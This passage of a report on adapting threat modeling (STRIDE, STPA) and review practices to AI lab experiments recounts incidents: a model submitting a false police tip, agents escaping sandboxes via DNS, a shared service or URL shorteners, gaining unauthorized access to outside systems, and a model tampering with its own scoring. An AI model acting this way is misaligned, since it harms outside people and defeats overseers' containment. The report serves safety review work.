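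Other prompts matter less here. For example, if someone makes the task store unavailable, the experiment does not start and the lab loses a morning of work.

### The false tip

An experiment can go wrong without any attacker. In a test on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted the form, writing that it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of a killer.

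Anthropic's Claude submitted a false homicide tip meant for the Philadelphia police, but the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic thinks the model was probably producing example content and had no goal that required misleading anyone, though it says its view may change.

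A team could have gone through most of the 49 prompts without thinking of this. Nobody had broken into anything or stolen a password, and the form worked as its designers intended. People usually use the spoofing prompt to ask whether an outsider could pose as part of their system. It might have helped here if the team had asked whether part of the system could pose as a witness, which is what happened.

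The repudiation prompt would have led the team to keep a log. Anthropic evidently had one, since it could quote the message, but it did not discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A team can answer the repudiation prompt by keeping a log without deciding who will read it or how soon.

The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models ran commands on an outside organization's server or reached data that its owner had restricted or charged for. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and described most of them as persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

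STRIDE fits these other cases better because the models gained access that nobody had given them. But a team would have to apply the elevation-of-privilege prompt to permissions on another organization's computers, which the team's own diagram would not show.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

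### When an assumption is wrong

In four earlier and more serious incidents, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told in these tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

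A threat model could easily have made this mistake worse if the team had written down "no internet access" as an assumption and used it to dismiss every threat to outside websites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks its partners to check that configuration before every evaluation.

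Anthropic also needed more than one search to find all four incidents. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. After finding the fourth incident in that set, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. A threat model that simply called for "transcripts" would not have prepared the lab to read them on this scale.

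In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time, but no longer is.

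In all five incidents, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. The rate of misbehavior in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

Anthropic also points out that labs run these evaluations many thousands of times. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 runs is 63 percent. STRIDE has no prompt about repetition, so a team might dismiss a threat because it is unlikely in any one run, without considering how many runs it has planned.

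Impossible tasks are another hazard. If the target of a cybersecurity test is offline, an agent may look for another way to finish and go outside the test's scope. A team considering denial of service would probably notice that the target could fail, but it might assume that the run would then end. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that every challenge can be solved.

### Harm to people outside the lab

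The STRIDE table has only two prompts for an outside party, which makes sense for a clinic that cannot secure its patients' phones. In the agent experiment, however, the lab's own software is the main danger to the website, and the lab can protect the website by restraining that software.

One fix is to treat the website as a process and give it all six prompts, which raises the total from 49 to 53. The new tampering prompt would lead the team to ask whether the agent could put false information into someone else's records, and that might well have caught the police tip.

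A data flow diagram would still leave out a victim's family and the detectives on the case because they exchange no data with the lab, but a convincing false tip could have hurt the family and wasted the detectives' time. Someone in the review has to ask who depends on the websites the agent might visit.

### When the product is the hazard

Some experiments are dangerous because of what they create. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or left room for it, to find out whether such tasks could help explain the kind of behavior seen in the incidents. In tests, the model attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with its own scoring. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

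In these tests, another language model simulated the result of every action the misaligned model took, so none affected a real system. This is an example of redesign, the mitigation that Microsoft's training ranked first.

STRIDE would cover part of the remaining danger. If the team drew the trained model as a data store, the information disclosure prompt would lead them to consider whether someone might steal it. But the prompts do not cover what authorized people do with the model, such as connecting it to real tools for a later project or publishing a paper that explains how to make one like it. They also do not cover whether the lab should train the model at all.

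The same is true of results. A transcript in which an agent finds a new way to break into a common program could help criminals. The table covers a thief who copies the transcript, but the researchers could do the same damage by publishing it.

### Can the team treat the agent as an untrusted insider?

Defenders of threat modeling can reply that the method already handles dangerous insiders. A bank can require a second signature on large payments without knowing which cashier is dishonest. In the experiment, the team can likewise draw a trust boundary around the agent and go through the prompts again with the agent as the attacker.

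This produces useful questions, such as whether the agent could change the transcripts to hide what it did, send the grader a false score, or cheat by reading the correct answers if they are in the task store. The team can deal with all three by denying the agent access to records and answers it doesn't need.

It would also have to drop Osterman's rule of ignoring attackers who can already run a program with the same privileges as the team's software. An agent already runs inside the system, so under that rule the team could ignore almost anything the agent did.

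AI labs already think in similar terms. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic considered harm caused mainly by the models' own actions and set aside threats in which people intending harm played a central part. Its researchers have also collected case studies to make such threats concrete. Anthropic lists agents that alter records, hide a code change or mislabel a transcript. Each could go into a STRIDE model as tampering.

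Treating the agent as an insider works best when the tool runner can block a harmful action, because the block stops the action regardless of the agent's motive. If the tool runner had needed a person's approval before submitting any form, the Philadelphia police would not have received the tip.

Picturing the agent as a disloyal employee is less useful for predicting what it might do, because it leads people to look for hidden aims and attempts to cover them up. In the four incidents with the outside partner, the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal their actions. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still went ahead with the attack. A team therefore also needs to consider what an obedient agent might do to finish its task.

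The reply also does not address dangerous research results. An agent can stay within all its permissions and still produce a result that the lab should not publish.

### Microsoft's reasons for changing its lifecycle

When Microsoft explained in February 2026 why it was extending the SDL to cover AI, it argued mainly that AI systems weaken trust boundaries. Conventional software can usually keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text. In the agent experiment, a web page might contain a sentence telling the agent to ignore its instructions and do something else, an attack known as prompt injection. The team can draw a boundary between the website and the tool runner, but the sentence crosses it along with the rest of the page.

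Microsoft gives several other reasons:

- *More ways in.* Harmful input can arrive through prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, model updates or an AI system's stored memory.
- *Less predictable output.* The same system can behave differently depending on its training data, the wording of a request and the other systems it uses.
- *Training data as a target.* An attacker who tampered with the training of a face-recognition login could make it accept a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle. Anyone with the picture could then get in.
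- *Speed.* Models and tools change faster than traditional reviews can keep up with, which leaves less time to observe long-term effects.

The extended SDL adds six areas of guidance: threat modeling for AI, monitoring of AI systems, protection of their memory, control over what each agent may do, procedures for publishing models, and ways to shut a system down safely. The last three would also be useful in research. A shutdown mechanism, for example, helps whether an attacker or an accident caused the problem.

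Most of the reasons still concern attacks on systems that Microsoft builds or uses, though the company says that AI risks often begin in business processes and user experience design, which the SDL did not traditionally cover. Microsoft argues for its reasons but gives no figures on how often its older threat models missed an AI problem.

### Three methods built for AI

A small study provides some evidence on whether newer methods do better. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues searched the research literature, chose three methods suited to generative AI, and applied them to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties.

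The first method, AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS), lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. The second, ADMIn, starts from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that adds AI components to the diagram and uses outside catalogues of attacks.

The researchers compared the results with OWASP's list of ten main risks for applications built on language models. One of the ten did not apply to this system.

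| Risk on OWASP's list | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Poisoning of data or models | Found | Found | Found |
| Unlimited use of computing resources | Found | Found | Found |
| Weaknesses in outside components | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
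| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leaks of the system's instructions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

None of the three methods found more than four of the nine risks. All three missed excessive agency (giving an AI system more freedom to act than is safe), which is the risk that matters most for the agent experiment. A lab that replaced STRIDE with one of these methods would get better reminders about malicious input but might still overlook the kind of hazard behind the police tip.

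Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including effort and the ability to find threats specific to AI. Every method got its lowest score for finding threats that involve how people and technology work together. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services.

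To adopt a method, the developers said they would need templates, a short training session, a clear owner for the work and a connection to their existing ticketing system. Much the same needs came up in the Dutch organizations.

The ratings are first impressions, because the developers read a report on the results instead of using the methods themselves. The study also covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched OWASP's categories. The study is better evidence that these methods have gaps than that one of them is best.

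### Starting from losses

Safety engineers have an alternative that does not need an attacker. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, a team starts with the losses it wants to prevent and looks for ways in which poor control could lead to them. A control can be a person's decision, a written rule or a piece of software. The method has four steps, shown here with the agent experiment:

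1. *Name the losses and hazards.* One loss is harm to people outside the lab. A hazard that could lead to it is an agent acting on a real organization's website without permission.
2. *Draw who controls what.* The researcher controls the agent through instructions, and the tool runner controls which actions reach the internet. The diagram also shows the feedback that each controller gets. For the researcher, this is the transcripts and any alerts.
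3. *Look for unsafe control actions.* These are decisions or commands that could lead to a hazard in the circumstances.
4. *Work out why each one might happen.* The causes might include a vague instruction, a false belief about the network or a warning that arrives too late.

The third step also uses prompts, because a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Way a control action can be unsafe | Example in the experiment |
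|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The researcher does not stop an agent that is contacting a real organization |
| Someone takes it when it is harmful | The tool runner submits a form on a police website |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The researcher turns on internet access before testing the monitoring |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Internet access stays on after the task that required it |

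The false tip fits this analysis well. The second row describes the event, and the fourth step would lead the team to ask why the tool runner might allow it. One reason is that the instructions banned several specific actions but did not mention forms. The team would also ask what feedback would show the researcher that something had gone wrong, which might have exposed the long delay before anyone noticed. These questions are easier to find now that the accident has happened.

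In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an existing threat model and scenario from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and produced a list of unsafe control actions. The safety case came from research on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they may be working against their developers. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and recommends it as an addition to labs' existing safety measures or a check on their coverage.

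This is encouraging, but the comparison was with unstructured analysis, not STRIDE, so it does not show which method would find more hazards in the agent experiment. Mylius also observed that none of the leading AI companies' published safety frameworks described in any detail a structured way of finding hazards.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA more broadly, to the processes of developing and deploying an AI system. It found that the method could reveal possible sources of harm at both stages, and it turned the approach into a guideline called PHASE. The development stage matters most for a lab's research.

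STPA has no catalogue of attacks, such as hidden instructions in a web page, so STRIDE's prompts and threat trees are still useful for identifying them. STPA also depends on the losses the team names in the first step. A team that lists only damage to the lab could complete all four steps and still overlook effects on the police.

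## What could an AI lab borrow for its risky research projects?

A lab could borrow six practices from software firms: rules on which projects need a review, a named advisor, a half-hour triage, a diagram-based review of dangerous projects, independent sign-off, and written exceptions. On plausible assumptions, the triage and the longer reviews would take about one full-time employee per 300 projects a year. Labs already review their models, and after several accidents in 2026 they began checking individual experiments more closely.

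### What labs review now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life from training to public release into three stages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the model trains and runs in environments cut off from the internet. Next, employees use it for real work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving to each new stage.

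OpenAI also stops work within a stage. On September 20, 2026, an agent doing a training task found a flaw in the settings for DNS (the system that matches internet names to addresses) and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the task. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

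During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", so it is a goal and not yet a condition for continuing a run.

Other labs also build their formal reviews around models. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, describing the model's abilities and safety, and a broader risk report every three to six months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for safety case reviews before the company released certain highly capable models or used some of them widely internally. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR,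 lists commitments to test models at set times and to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the necessary protections are in place.

Unlike a review of a model before release, a review of an experiment has to determine whether the particular setup, with its tools, network access and number of runs, could cause harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been released when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a pre-release review could not have examined that experiment.

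Model reviews may also use a harm threshold that is too high for experiments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A false police tip is far less severe, but a lab should still try to prevent it.

Labs have started to review experiments too, often in response to accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI then paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume, according to OpenAI's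 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic had already done something similar with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. In April 2026, it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating, and required each one to pass a new check before returning to training.

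These reviews of experiments mainly cover containment and the quality of training tasks. Neither company appears to have published a short procedure for asking what could go wrong in each research project and who could get hurt.

### Which projects need a review?

Nobody has measured whether Microsoft's three criteria for the SDL picked out the right products. Their advantage is that a manager can check whether a product meets them without relying on the team's opinion of its own project.

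A lab can't copy the criteria, because Microsoft wrote them for software that people would use and Snowflake even treated prototypes as low risk. It could instead require triage for any project that meets one of these conditions:

- The model can run code or use tools that affect anything outside the experiment.
- The team has reduced the model's normal safeguards.
- The team is training a model to misbehave or to become better at something dangerous.
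- An outside partner runs the experiment or supplies its environment.
- The project could produce a model, dataset or finding that would help someone cause harm.

OpenAI relies more on the model's capability. In August 2026, it required its strictest security for work involving Astra, a model then in development, and for all other cyber-related work. A lab can apply such a rule automatically. But the experiment behind the police tip used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a rule based only on capability would probably have exempted it.

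It would also be safer to ask whether the model could reach the internet if one setting were wrong, rather than whether the project has internet access. In the four incidents with Anthropic's outside partner, the testers would have answered no to the second question and been wrong.

The criteria can also leave out a whole category of work. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and tightened the isolation of its internal systems. It later admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations, where the incidents happened. A lab should therefore compare its list of reviewed projects with its computing records from time to time, to find projects the criteria missed.

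### A named advisor

Microsoft never published a comparison of products with and without a security advisor, and AWS's good results with volunteers may only reflect which teams took part. The evidence for including someone who knows the system well is slightly better, since one of the automotive teams relied heavily on such a person.

Microsoft's advisors could follow a product for two years, but a research project may last two weeks, so a lab would do better to assign an advisor to each research group than to each project. The advisor should remain responsible after the last run, until the group has decided who may use the results and what to delete.

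The job also requires knowledge that a conventional security engineer may lack. For example, Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the first sentence still applies, but the second becomes false and may lead the model to think that real websites are part of a simulation.

An advisor who works closely with a group may become reluctant to delay its projects, especially if they share credit for its papers. Someone else should therefore approve the most dangerous projects. An advisor with too many groups won't have time to read their plans, even though the advisor's name will be on every form.

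### Half an hour on the worst case

Triage like Mozilla's is cheap, but no firm has reported how often it rates a dangerous project too low.

A lab could keep Mozilla's format, in which an analyst and someone who knows the project spend half an hour on the worst reasonable outcomes. It would need a new scale, because Mozilla's scale mostly measures press coverage and lost working time. The scale below is an illustration.

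| Level | Worst effect while the experiment runs | Worst effect of what it produces |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | Nobody outside the project notices | The results would not help anyone do harm |
| MEDIUM | A nuisance that the lab can quickly undo | The results slightly help people who already have the skills to do harm |
| HIGH | Someone acts on false information, or the agent enters an outside system | The results reveal a serious weakness that nobody has fixed |
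| MAXIMUM | Serious injury, or lasting damage to many organizations | A stolen model or dataset could help people cause mass harm |

As on Mozilla's scale, the rating is the highest level in either column. The police tip would be rated HIGH, but only if someone in the meeting thought of it. The agent was visiting randomly selected pages, so the analyst could have asked which real page would be the worst place to submit invented information. Police and emergency services are fairly obvious answers.

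The analyst also needs to know how many agents or runs the team plans. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. A mistake that would be a nuisance from one agent could shut down a small website if 10,000 made it at once.

If the two people can't agree on a level, they should choose the higher one. OpenAI has likewise treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out.

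Mozilla also tells analysts to ignore existing defenses, which would be harder at a lab. If every project with a capable agent has to assume that all containment might fail, nearly all of them will rate HIGH or MAXIMUM, and the triage will not save any work. As with Google's pre-approved frameworks, security staff could thoroughly review one standard sealed environment, and the triage could then take it into account for projects that use it unchanged. Someone would still have to check the configuration before every run, or the lab would again be relying on an untested assumption that the model was offline.

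An unfamiliar danger may still seem too far-fetched to discuss. The lab can reduce this problem by giving analysts a short collection of past accidents, including those at other labs.

### A diagram for high-impact projects

Researchers have measured diagram-based review more thoroughly than the other five practices. In their studies, both students and professionals found real threats but overlooked others. A lab has good reason to use the method on projects rated HIGH or MAXIMUM, but should expect it to miss some hazards.

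OpenAI's July accident shows how much depends on what the diagram includes. The models had access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software components. They wrote files to it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other, and they also used it to reach the internet.

If the team had drawn Artifactory as a data store, the diagram would have shown several "isolated" agents connected to it. An arrow from Artifactory to the internet would have shown the second problem. A team could easily leave out such a service because it supports many experiments without being part of any one of them. They could just as easily forget DNS, which was the route out in September.

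Permitted tools need the same attention. Claude used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. A reviewer who knew only that the tool had limits might have dismissed the threat.

When reviewing research projects, the reviewers would start from the losses they want to prevent, as in STPA. They would treat the agent as a possible attacker and consider all six STRIDE threat categories for outside websites.

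A lab can then test the result in a way that the clinic could not, because it has access to the possible attacker, the model itself. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. The model works under close human supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. If it escapes, it must stop and report the escape.

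A model that fails to escape the sandbox may succeed on a later attempt, so Anthropic recommends extensive testing before an evaluation that will run hundreds or thousands of times. These tests also don't cover harm the model could do with the access it is supposed to have.

### Independent sign-off before the risk increases

Microsoft's Final Security Review could change a product even late in its development, but the company's figures do not isolate its effect on security.

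A research project may never have a release, so the lab has to choose other points for sign-off. Reasonable ones are the first run with real tools or live internet access, a large increase in the number of runs, a switch to a more capable model, and the publication of results. For a project that trains a dangerous model, sign-off has to come before training, because the lab will need to protect the model as soon as it exists.

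OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller ones to study the model's behavior and test the safeguards. This gave it a chance to find problems while the possible damage was still limited.

Reviewers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that people had dismissed some of its automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. For projects rated MAXIMUM, a lab could require a second person to approve each dismissal.

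Even a careful review before use can miss how a model will behave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* acknowledges that audits before release had not warned the company of misalignment as severe as that in the four incidents. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured test with no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

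Sign-off should therefore apply only to the setup that the reviewers saw, and monitoring has to continue afterwards.

### Written exceptions with a named owner

Microsoft described how teams could get an exception to a security requirement, but gave no figures on how often exceptions later caused problems. The argument for recording exceptions rests mostly on common sense and on cases such as the 2016 key that Microsoft left in use.

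OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. A lab could do the same for an experiment. For example, an exception might allow an agent to use the live internet for 500 runs before Friday, with a named researcher watching the alerts. The exception would lapse if the team switched models or added a tool. The researcher would need the authority to stop the experiment and a deputy to take over while they slept.

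Exceptions should have an end date, because otherwise nobody has to reconsider them. A lab could publish, at least internally, how many it has granted and renewed. If it grants dozens of exceptions to the same requirement, either the requirement is unreasonable or people have learned they can ignore it. The exception form can also become a formality that the owner signs without understanding the risk.

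The lab needs a default for cases where nobody can decide. OpenAI adopted one in August 2026 for its most urgent security alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule applied to the DNS incident a month later, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. OpenAI can now cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay in a future incident would probably come from deciding to give the order.

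### The main objections

Research plans can change from day to day, which might make a review obsolete before the experiment begins. But many changes don't affect the hazard. A team can keep its rating if it rewrites its analysis code or tries different mathematics questions, but it needs a new rating if it adds a web browser. Microsoft's agile teams handled a similar problem by modeling only what was new or changing in each sprint.

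This reply assumes somebody notices the important changes. Automatic records would help, for example by alerting the advisor when a project gains network access. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 1, 2027, for central records of all the company's critical AI development. AI would then search these records for security threats and worrying behavior.

Experts could become a bottleneck, as they did at Snowflake, and Anthropic's experience makes this a serious objection. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the software flagged. Reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the company could fix them, and the freeze followed.

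Triage and standard environments would reduce the number of projects that need an expert. Automation can do some of the remaining work, such as checking configurations and testing sandboxes by attacking them. People still have to judge unusual cases, so the lab has to be willing to start fewer dangerous projects when its reviewers are busy. Otherwise, the queue will put pressure on reviewers to approve projects quickly.

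Leaders can overrule reviewers, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explicitly allows it. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Microsoft's executives had similar power over its security advisors.

No review procedure can prevent a leader from overriding it, because someone has to be in charge of the company. A lab can discourage overrides by requiring the leader to write down the reasons and send them to the board. Outsiders may help too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company, under rules for disputes and publication. Assessors with this kind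 of access could also examine a sample of overrides.

Labs also lack the steady outside reports from which software firms learned what they had missed. Thousands of people look for flaws in Windows, and Microsoft can trace each report to a failure in its process. Outsiders seldom see a lab's experiments. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not have reported the false tip because their website never forwarded it to them.

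This is the hardest objection to answer, but labs have some substitutes. They can search their own transcripts and learn from each other's accidents. OpenAI's disclosure about its July incident prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own first three incidents. OpenAI also lets any employee propose that the company make an incident public.

Automated attacks could supply more examples. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared their results with those of an automated system. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the system did better than the best human entry in 23 of 24 cases and equaled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks or months. But these were attacks on one well-defined safeguard. A research plan would be harder for an automated system to attack, because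 part of the difficulty is working out what counts as harm.

### What would it cost?

Suppose a lab starts 300 projects a year that meet its criteria. Two people spend half an hour triaging each one, which comes to 300 person-hours. They send 20 percent, or 60 projects, to a full review that takes 25 person-hours, about as long as the student teams spent on a STRIDE model. The full reviews add 1,500 person-hours, for a total of 1,800 a year, or about one full-time post.

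The number of full reviews and the length of each one matter far more than the length of the triage.

| Assumptions | Person-hours a year | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,800 | 1.0 |
| Triage takes an hour instead of half an hour | 2,100 | 1.2 |
| 40 percent of projects get a full review | 3,300 | 1.8 |
| A full review takes 100 person-hours | 6,300 | 3.5 |
| Every project gets a full review, with no triage | 7,500 | 4.2 |

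The 100-hour figure is roughly one person's work over the two to three weeks that Mandiant's consultants give for a full review. The 25-hour figure may be too low, because an experiment with several agents and shared services could easily take longer to review than the students' newspaper system.

Specialists would do only part of the work. If each full review involves four people, one of them a specialist, the specialist spends about six hours on it. Adding half of the triage time brings the total to 525 specialist hours a year, less than a third of a full-time post. The researchers would do the rest, averaging a little over four hours per project. One specialist might still have a long queue if many teams submitted their plans in the same week.

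The budget leaves out repeat reviews, the advisors' other work and the cost of making the experiments safer. That last cost could be much larger. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it monitors. Compared with expenses like that, the cost of one or even four posts would be small for a large lab, and research delays would probably cause more resistance than salaries.

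The lab should also set aside time to check its triage. It could give a full review to 30 projects chosen at random from the 240 it had rated too low-risk to need one, which would take 750 person-hours. If none of the 30 were dangerous, the lab could be fairly confident that fewer than about one in ten of the 240 were. A sample of 12 would take only 300 hours, but even if none of those were dangerous, the proportion among the 240 could still be as high as about one in five.

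### Estimating what the reviewers missed

A lab can estimate how many hazards its full reviews miss by having two teams examine the same project separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 valid hazards and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists, for a total of 16 different hazards.

The first team found six of the second team's 10 hazards, or 60 percent. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the first team probably found about 60 percent of the total as well. Its 12 hazards would then be 60 percent of 20. The usual formula gives the same answer:

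12 × 10 / 6 = 20

So there are an estimated four hazards that neither team found. This method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

The two automotive teams provide a real example, although they used different methods. The STRIDE team found 12 valid threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, with six in common, which gives an estimated total of 26. Together they found 19, which suggests there were about seven more that neither team found. On that estimate, the STRIDE team found 46 percent of the total and the eSTRIDE team 50 percent, well below the upper limits calculated from their combined list.

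Estimates from one project are very rough. In the example with 12 and 10 hazards, an overlap of five would suggest that there were seven hazards neither team found, while an overlap of seven would suggest only two. The result can therefore depend on whether "the agent leaks a key" and "a website obtains a password" count as the same hazard. The lab should agree on rules for matching hazards in advance and combine the results from several projects. A second team on ten projects would add 250 person-hours a year.

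Combining projects will not correct for blind spots that the teams share. Suppose there are ten more hazards that neither team would ever think of, perhaps because everyone involved is a security engineer and the hazards concern people outside the lab. The two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the formula still gives 20, but the true total is 30. Fourteen hazards are missing from both lists, while the formula implies only four.

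A milder version of the problem arises when some hazards are easier to see than others. Both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the lists look more complete than they are. The estimate is therefore likely to be too low, and a lab should treat it as a rough minimum.

Anthropic ran a second check on a sample of its training data and rewards, looking for conflicts with its written principles for Claude. The check found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Under the formula, a second list with nothing new on it gives an estimate of zero missed problems. That result could mean that the existing reviews were very good, or that they had the same blind spots as the second check.

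The lab can make the estimate more useful by choosing teams that think differently. One might be security engineers using STRIDE, and the other safety specialists using STPA, along with someone from outside the company. The teams should not see each other's lists or have the same AI model draft them, because teams that start from the same model's suggestions are likely to miss what the model missed.
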